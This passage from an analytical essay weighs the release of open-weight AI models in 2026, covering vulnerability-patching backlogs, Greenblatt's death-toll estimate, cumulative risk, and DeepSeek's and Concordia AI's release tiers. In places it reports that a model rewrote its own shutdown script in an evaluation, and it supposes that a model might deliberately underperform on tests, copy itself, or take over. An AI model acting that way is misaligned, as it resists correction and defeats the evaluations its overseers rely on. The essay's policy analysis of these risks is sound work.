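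None of these finds required public weights for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai had not yet released them. By noze's count, the security company Clouditera submitted 56% of the flaws, and another security company and two university laboratories submitted most of the rest. Selected partners had early access to GLM-5.3, and anyone could already download GLM-5.2. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, who would not need a copy of the model. Finding the flaws that Fasano and colleagues credit to Claude Mythos Preview did not require public weights either.

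Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixing is slow. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software:

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, since some of the reports were recent, but a patch only helps the people who install it. Z.ai's ledger doesn't give the share of flaws that have been patched. It lists 53 flaws as public and 2,383 as not public, and those that aren't public may or may not have been patched.

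Much of the delay comes from checking. Outside security firms review many of the candidate flaws Claude finds before anyone reports them, and Anthropic describes this human review as the slowest step. The firms confirmed 94% of those they checked, so false alarms are not the main problem there. False alarms can be the main problem elsewhere, as in an earlier experiment, cited by noze, where AI agents produced 759 crashes that led to just nine confirmed new flaws.

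Maintainers have their own backlog. In an April 2026 message published by Openwall (2026), which runs mailing lists for security specialists, a member of a team that handles vulnerability reports wrote that its processes were "bursting at the seams". The team tries to keep each flaw secret for up to 90 days while developers prepare a fix, but the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks.

If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month and already receive 500 reports, a model that adds 300 more doesn't increase the number they fix, although it may help them choose which to fix first. An attacker with the same model needs only one unfixed flaw. So while the backlog lasts, a model that is better at finding flaws probably helps attackers more than defenders.

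Models that check reports and write patches are more useful to defenders. According to a complaint in the Openwall message, overloaded developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services. A developer who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can get the same help without sending the report anywhere. But fixing a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it, so last year's open model may be good enough.

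### Safety research that needs the weights

Some safety research needs only a hosted model. For example, researchers can measure how often a model agrees to harmful requests by sending it such requests and grading the answers. Other research requires either the weights or a developer willing to run the experiment.

One kind of research looks inside the model. Each layer of a model produces long lists of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can record these while the model refuses a request or gives a false answer despite having the information to give a correct one. They look for a pattern that appears only in those cases, then strengthen or erase it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A hosted service usually returns only the text, so researchers can't run this experiment on it.

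Other research involves retraining the model. Researchers may train a copy to deceive people and then check whether their detection methods catch it, or attack a model's safeguards to see how long they last. Some hosted services allow fine-tuning, but their providers screen for harmful training data, which these experiments use. Open weights also stay the same, so another laboratory can repeat the work years later.

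Most of this research doesn't need the newest model. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, trained their own small models for the Deep Ignorance experiment. A new release helps when researchers need a model with an ability that earlier open models lack, for instance to check whether a method for catching deception still works on a model that can detect when it is being tested.

Developers can also let outside researchers study their models without publishing anything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI arranged for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models had behaved, including models that outsiders could not download, such as the prototype. The drawback is that the company chooses the researchers and can end the arrangement, although METR and Redwood planned to publish its terms.

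Missing safety details reduce the value of open weights for research by very different amounts.

| Research question | What researchers need | What they lose without the safety details |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model agree to harmful requests? | A hosted model | Little, since they can measure it |
| What happens inside it when it refuses? | The weights | Some clues about where to look |
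| How much retraining do its safeguards survive? | The weights | A clear starting point, because they don't know which safeguards it has |
| Which part of the training made it safer? | Copies from before and after that training, and the data | Nearly everything |

GLM-5.3 is an example of the last problem. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives detailed benchmark scores and instructions for running the model, but it does not describe the safety training or what the company changed during the two-week delay before release. Z.ai does acknowledge in the card that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai had not intended such a large improvement at exploiting flaws.

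Safety researchers want to know how a model picks up a dangerous skill that its developer didn't plan. They can compare GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 to see what changed inside the model, since the two share a base model and both are public. They would need Z.ai's records to learn which practice tasks caused the change.

### Greenblatt's estimate: 100,000 deaths a year, and possibly worth it

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Greenblatt still concluded that the benefits, including those to safety research, were probably larger.

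Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a catastrophe. Greenblatt estimates that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people and guesses that such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The estimate of 100,000 therefore implies an increase about three times as large, or some chance of much deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent people would try.

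If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large, and would consider such releases harmful if they had no effect on bigger dangers.

The bigger danger is that AI systems able to do all human intellectual work escape human control. Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce that risk by helping researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public and governments more aware of what AI can do.

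With about 8.2 billion people alive, 20% is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open releases would then prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it reduced the larger risk by one part in 16,000. Needing such a small reduction explains how someone can accept so many deaths, but the effect is also far too small for anyone to measure. If the releases increased the larger risk by the same amount instead, they would cause another 100,000 expected deaths. The argument therefore depends much more on whether open weights reduce or increase the larger risk than on the size of the change. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could increase it by helping outsiders make AI more capable in general.

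The conclusion also has several conditions:

- **The comparison is with a world that has no such open models** and where hosted models have strong safeguards against helping with bioweapons. If those safeguards are weak, or an equally capable open model already exists, one more release causes fewer of the deaths.
- **Developers don't give researchers enough access.** If they gave safety researchers better access to closed models, Greenblatt thinks the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower.
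- **Society handles the larger risk badly.** If governments and companies could be trusted to manage it, the deaths would probably not be worth accepting.
- **The models are below a higher level of danger.** Greenblatt expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help.

The last condition needs checking again, because open-weight models have improved a great deal since 2025. To survive independently, a model would have to break into other people's computers and stay there. OpenAI's models broke into other people's computers in July 2026, and the best open-weight models are now close to the leading closed ones at hacking. That doesn't show that any of them could keep itself running for long, but they are closer to being able to than they were.

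Greenblatt called such releases "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declined to campaign for them, but thought that people mainly worried about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against them either. In Greenblatt's view, developers should at least filter virology out of the training data, and failing to test seriously for the danger would be unacceptable. Filtering would reduce the expected deaths while preserving most of the research value. If a developer releases the weights without describing its data or tests, outsiders can't tell whether it has met even these minimum demands.

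### Objections from Greenblatt's readers

One reader thought Greenblatt had overestimated how much large models help safety research. The reader had looked for studies that used the full DeepSeek R1 or V3 and found few, because researchers mostly worked with models of 8 billion to 32 billion weights. If so, developers could keep publishing small models and hold back large ones, which become dangerous sooner. They could also filter biology out of small models without losing many customers, since customers tend to prefer large models. The reply was that researchers did use models with 70 billion weights, and that large models would become more useful as the tools for studying them improved.

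GLM-5.3 lends this objection some support. Its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month but listed only three fine-tuned versions, compared with 37 compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Researchers don't always upload the versions they fine-tune, so the true number is higher, but few people seem to be fine-tuning a model with 753 billion weights.

Other readers thought the number of deaths was too high or too low. One pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to cause enormous damage and rarely use them, which suggests that few of them want to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk, but worried that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. Another reader thought an increase of 0.1 points was too low.

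The strongest objection to the argument for release is that a capable model might deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, so that the developer underestimates it and publishes the weights. Copies could then spread and run without supervision, and the release would cause the disaster that the safety research was meant to prevent. This is harder to rule out if the developer doesn't publish its test results.

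### Concentrated power

Some supporters of open weights worry more about who controls AI than about criminals using it. If a handful of companies own the only highly capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. A government could pressure those companies, or its leaders could use the models to watch opponents and to replace officials who might refuse an order. If a model's weights have been released, nobody can cut off its users.

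Hugging Face experienced a mild form of this dependence when someone else's rules prevented it from investigating an attack on its own servers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued afterwards that AI safety won't come from "any single company working in secret" and called for every defender to have broad access to AI. Delangue runs a business built on sharing models, but Greenblatt, who has no such business, also thought that greater public awareness of AI would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted coup.

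Public weights are only a partial remedy for concentrated power. A would-be dictator can also download them and remove the model's refusals. Power also depends on computing, since someone with a million processors can run far more copies of a model than a newspaper or an opposition party can. And the strongest open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones by several months, a gap that could be decisive if AI progressed fast enough.

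Missing safety training details further weaken open weights as a remedy for the control that hosted services have over their users. People who switch to an undocumented model escape that control, but they are still affected by whatever the developer trained into the weights, such as the political slant that CAISI found in Kimi K2 Thinking.

This is hard to weigh against deaths from hacking or disease. Analysts can estimate cybercrime from past incidents, but they have no record of AI-assisted coups from which to calculate a rate. The protection also comes from having several good open models from independent developers, so the contribution of any one release is hard to estimate. The first capable open model may provide far more protection than the tenth, which may add hardly any.

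Even with an estimate of how much a release would lower the chance of a lasting dictatorship, somebody would have to decide how many deaths would be as bad as that dictatorship. Suppose two people agree on every fact about the model, including that releasing it would lower the chance by one in a million. If one considers a lasting dictatorship as bad as a billion deaths and the other considers it as bad as 10 million, the first would value the reduction as much as saving 1,000 lives and the second as much as saving ten.

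## How one release changes the case for the next

A release that adds little danger by itself can still matter if it is one of a series. Once people have downloaded a model, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next release, and it may also make that release happen sooner.

### Ten small steps

Suppose AI misuse causes 100 units of harm a year and each new open-weight model raises the total by 5%. Each developer compares the harm expected with its model to the current level, finds a small increase, and releases the model. After ten releases, annual harm is 100 × 1.05^10, or about 163 units.

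| Releases so far | Harm per year | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 units | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 122 units | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 128 units | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 units | 5% | 63% |

Each of the ten developers correctly estimated the increase from its own release, but nobody had to decide whether the total increase of 63% was acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* warned about this problem in its 2025 and 2026 editions. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has changed what they can safely release.

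Hacking scores rose similarly in 2026. The best open-weight score on ExploitBench was 24.4% in June (GLM-5.2), 32.2% in July (Kimi K3) and 54.4% in August (GLM-5.3). A rule allowing the release of models that scored up to 25 points above the best open one would have permitted both later releases, although together they raised the best score by 30 points in under three months.

The harms from successive releases often don't add up the way the 5% calculation assumes. An attacker who downloads a better model usually stops using the old one, so ten equally capable models add much less than ten times the harm that the first one added. Defenders may also gain from each release. If every release caused 5 units of harm and prevented 6, ten of them would make the world safer. Accumulated harm is most worrying where models keep improving faster than defenders can respond, as seems to be happening with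 the backlog of unpatched software flaws.

A developer can also reply that it can't recall the earlier models. If the total is already 163 units, withholding the eleventh model prevents an increase of about 8 units but doesn't reduce the 163. That is correct, so comparing a release with the current world is still the right way to estimate what that release adds. But it's a mistake to accept every small increase without ever setting a limit on the total.

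### Would someone else release it anyway?

Developers can argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because a competitor will soon publish an equal one. In the earlier worked example, a release added 50 units of harm a year, but only for the five months before an equal model would have appeared, or about 21 units in total. That calculation is right only if the competitor would have published on the same date even if the first developer had withheld its model.

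Suppose two developers have equally capable models ready, and each expects the other to publish. Each correctly concludes that withholding its own model would change nothing, so each estimates its marginal risk at zero. Both publish, and the world is 50 units a year worse off. If each was willing to hold back as long as the other did, an agreement would have prevented all of that harm.

A release can also help competitors build their next models. Tse and colleagues see this as a benefit of open weights, because later developers need less computing power, money and time, and groups with few resources can build on existing systems. The same savings let developers build dangerous models sooner. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, whose MIT licence allows commercial use and modification, so a competitor with enough hardware and skill could have started from the same weights.

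Another developer could also copy Z.ai's training methods without using its weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the model's practice tasks, and a separate agent to check that each task was solvable and grade the attempts. Publishing methods for making a model more capable is therefore riskier in this respect than publishing how often the model refuses harmful requests, which does little to help anyone build a stronger one.

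Speeding up the next generation of open models even slightly can add about as much harm as the current release causes directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next generation will add 120 units of harm a year, and that the current release helps developers finish it two months early. That adds 120 × 2/12 = 20 units, which nearly doubles the 21 units in the example.

It is hard to tell how much this happens in practice. Kimi K3's weights came out in late July and GLM-5.3 followed in August, but Z.ai must have begun work on GLM-5.3 before K3 was released. Over so short a period, competition probably has more effect on when a developer releases a model and how long it tests the model first than on what it builds.

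Developers also learn from each other what customers and governments will tolerate, which can make releases safer. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that Alibaba and Tencent have since announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. They may have been copying Moonshot, or all three may have been responding to the same worries about hacking.

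Secrecy can spread in the same way. If a model sells well without any account of its safety training, the next developer has less reason to write one, or to run a test that nobody will ask about and whose results might be embarrassing. In an earlier example, a proper test before release prevented an average of 20 units of harm per model. If two of the next ten developers skip that test because a competitor's undocumented model did well, they add 40 units of harm, four times the yearly harm from companies that build unprotected products on the original model. Nobody has measured this influence, but it could be the most harmful result of leaving out the safety details, even though it doesn't affect the model itself.

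### Moving baselines and fixed limits

A release rule that compares a new model with the best existing ones loosens whenever someone publishes a better model. A rule can instead set a fixed limit, such as forbidding the release of any model that would let a beginner make a known pathogen.

Comparing a new model with one already released is easier than applying a fixed limit on danger, because a developer can run the same tests on both without estimating how many attacks a given score will lead to. Comparison also avoids pointless restrictions. A fixed limit prevents total danger from gradually rising, but somebody has to decide how much danger is too much and then measure it.

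A fixed limit of 50% on ExploitBench would have blocked the release of GLM-5.3, the first of the three open-weight models to pass that score. If another developer finished a model in 2027 that scored 52% and was no better than GLM-5.3 at anything else, the limit would block that model too. Withholding it would protect almost nobody, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3, and might deprive defenders of a cheaper tool. Most of a fixed limit's benefit therefore comes from stopping the first model to cross it, and that requires every developer able to cross it to comply.

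Two documents published in late 2026 combine comparisons with fixed limits, and the way they do so affects how well they control accumulation.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes in detail the tiers that determine whether DeepSeek can publish a model's weights.

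| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Level with or ahead of the strongest open-weight model, but behind the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, protective measures, tests without the service's filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
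| L3 | Level with or ahead of the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented margin of safety, and committee approval |

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) explains that DeepSeek assigns a tier separately in each of the four areas, regardless of the model's overall ranking. This is sensible, because a model with average general scores could still be the best available at hacking.

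DeepSeek's red lines are fixed limits on how much danger it will accept. It takes them from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where a model will run, who might cause harm with it and what it would enable them to do. DeepSeek uses the comparison with other models to decide how closely it has to examine a model.

L1 is the weak point, because if another company publishes a model well over a red line, a slightly worse DeepSeek model falls into L1 and needs no red-line analysis. DeepSeek does say it will not go ahead with any release whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. It also promises to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution a model makes to risk, which is what the objection about small steps requires. But 程 does not report how large a cumulative contribution would stop a release.

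The tiers also undermine the argument that someone else will release an equal model anyway. If two companies follow this policy, the second release depends on the first, because once one company publishes its model, a slightly weaker model from the other drops from L2 to L1 and becomes easier to publish.

Few models are likely to reach L3 while open-weight models remain months behind the closed ones. The tier also depends on the tests used, so a company that chooses its own tests has some influence over it. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 for finding software flaws, where it narrowly beat Mythos 5, but in L2 for exploiting them. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been in L1 on Moonshot's own hacking test, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher. It would have been in at least L2 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where no earlier open-weight model had done as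 well.

The boundary of L3 depends on how advanced closed models are. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve safeguards. More open-weight models will reach L3 if closed developers slow down and open ones don't. If closed developers speed up, a model that would have needed a documented margin of safety may no longer need one, even though it is just as dangerous.

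### What DeepSeek would test and publish

DeepSeek approves its hosted service and its open weights separately. Before publishing weights, it will test the model without the hosted version's filters. In a recent outside evaluation by Concordia AI, DeepSeek's V4-Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who downloads the weights would run the model without those filters.

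Switching off the filters is still a milder test than retraining the model as an attacker would, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No published account of DeepSeek's policy mentions such retraining as a requirement, so a model could pass with its refusals intact and become much more dangerous after someone fine-tunes it.

Under the policy, DeepSeek promises a model card for every general-purpose model, describing the training data, the areas of risk it tested, a summary of the results and its reasons for publishing. That would be much better documentation than the report for DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned none of the five safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for.

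Outsiders may learn least about the most dangerous models, though. DeepSeek will record an L3 model's margin of safety internally but, according to ChinaTechNews, does not commit to publishing the full analysis. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. DeepSeek could therefore state in a model card that the margin was sufficient without giving outsiders any way to check.

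The DeepSeek ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should make it harder to suppress a bad result. But the committee answers to the company, and 刘 questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

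The policy may not be in force. 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website on 4 December, a day after it appeared, although users had saved copies. The site had no explanation. DeepSeek may have been correcting the document or may have changed its mind.

### The three zones of Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, sorts models by how dangerous they are, regardless of what else is available.

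- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the model's refusals or fine-tunes it for harm. The developer can publish the weights with ordinary safety practices and documentation.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the sites that host the model take further precautions. The developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

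Under the framework, a model over a red line stays in the red zone even if a worse one is already public, which avoids the weakness in DeepSeek's L1. The framework also requires developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through fine-tuning. It sets lower limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones because developers can't monitor or withdraw open-weight models after release.

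Comparisons with other models are still useful for deciding how much testing a model needs. A model ahead of the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind it needs only simplified checks. This saves effort, but as the frontier advances, a model could be well behind it and still cross a red line, and simplified checks might not reveal this.

Even the framework's limits can change, because they depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack. For example, a model that would be too dangerous today might be acceptable once every DNA company screens its orders. Such changes are easier to defend than those in DeepSeek's L1, because the framework's limits loosen when the world becomes better protected, not merely when someone else publishes a dangerous model.

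Tse and colleagues and DeepSeek also differ on which dangers to consider. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open weights make worse because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases it. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. DeepSeek already tests for it, including for models that resist being changed or shut down. Testing seems safer, because the weights can't be recalled if the evidence appears after release.

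Neither document gives a number for the total risk society should accept from all open-weight models together. Tse and colleagues ask for "holistic judgment" and regular reviews. A developer that honestly places ten models in a row in the green zone could still contribute to a large total risk, particularly if other developers do the same.

### What the GLM-5.3 delay bought

Staged release is the main option between publishing everything at once and publishing nothing. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks in August 2026 while vetted security partners tested the model. It published the model's hacking scores before the weights, which gave defenders some warning.

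The delay also gave outsiders time to object. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page. OpenAI sells competing models. Z.ai published the weights as planned.

Attackers may not have had to wait for the weights. Z.ai's subscribers could already use GLM-5.3 through its hosted service, which did not block Ament and colleagues when they later used the model to build attacks on Firefox. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back the main model's weights. People had been using Flash for some time under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai confirmed that it was the developer. If Flash is nearly as good at hacking as the main model, the delay in releasing the main model's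 weights gave even less protection.

Commey's formula roughly estimates the chance that a delay will let defenders finish preparing in time. The figures below use an assumed average of about a year for attackers to find a substitute.

| Average time defenders need | Two-week delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 62% | 96% | 96% |
| Five months | 9% | 40% | 68% |
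| Two years | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Two weeks may be long enough to patch a few urgent flaws or warn customers, but it is much too short to clear a backlog of thousands of flaws or replace old hospital equipment. If attackers need only two weeks on average to find a way in through the hosted service, the chance in the top left falls from 62% to 43%.

Weak safeguards undid some, but not all, of the benefits the delay could have had. If the partners found flaws in other companies' software and those companies fixed them, the fixes still protect people. Any time spent improving the model's refusals added little protection against determined attackers, because copies without refusals appeared within days of the release.

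Z.ai has not described what it changed during the two weeks, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time it spent on lasting protection. If it had published what its partners found and how long the fixes took, the next developer considering a delay could better judge whether two weeks was enough or whether to wait two months. Kimi K3's eleven-day delay was more informative because the British and American government testers published their results.

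### Opening a model in steps

Thinking Machines Lab wants to turn delays like these into a regular process for its more capable models. Under its approach, a developer would begin with options such as a monitored hosted service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted defenders. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports and use what it learned to decide on the next step.

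Thinking Machines asks both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The second question is difficult because defenders prepare by working with capable models, but each increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The company also wants the stages of a release to move quickly, so that what defenders learn doesn't go out of date. Competition also limits how long the stages can usefully last. If another developer will publish an equal model in five months, a staged release that takes eight months gives little extra protection in the last three.

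Thinking Machines has not yet tested this approach on a hard case, because its Inkling models were not among the most capable available. It has not said what evidence would be enough to move a more dangerous model from one stage to the next, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the process would ever stop a release.

Tse and colleagues suggest another intermediate step, in which only approved users can download the weights. This would let researchers study a model's internals and retrain it without releasing it to everyone. But a single leak makes the weights public. If 50 organisations receive a copy and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Approved downloads therefore suit a small number of careful recipients, and a developer should not offer them for a model whose public release would be catastrophic.

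Thinking Machines points out that a model held back today may become less risky to release later. This can happen because defenders have patched their systems, or because another developer has published something equally dangerous. Both reduce the marginal risk of release, but the second also makes the world more dangerous. A developer reviewing an earlier decision to hold back a model should record which of these happened, so that it doesn't mistake a competitor's reckless release for progress in safety.
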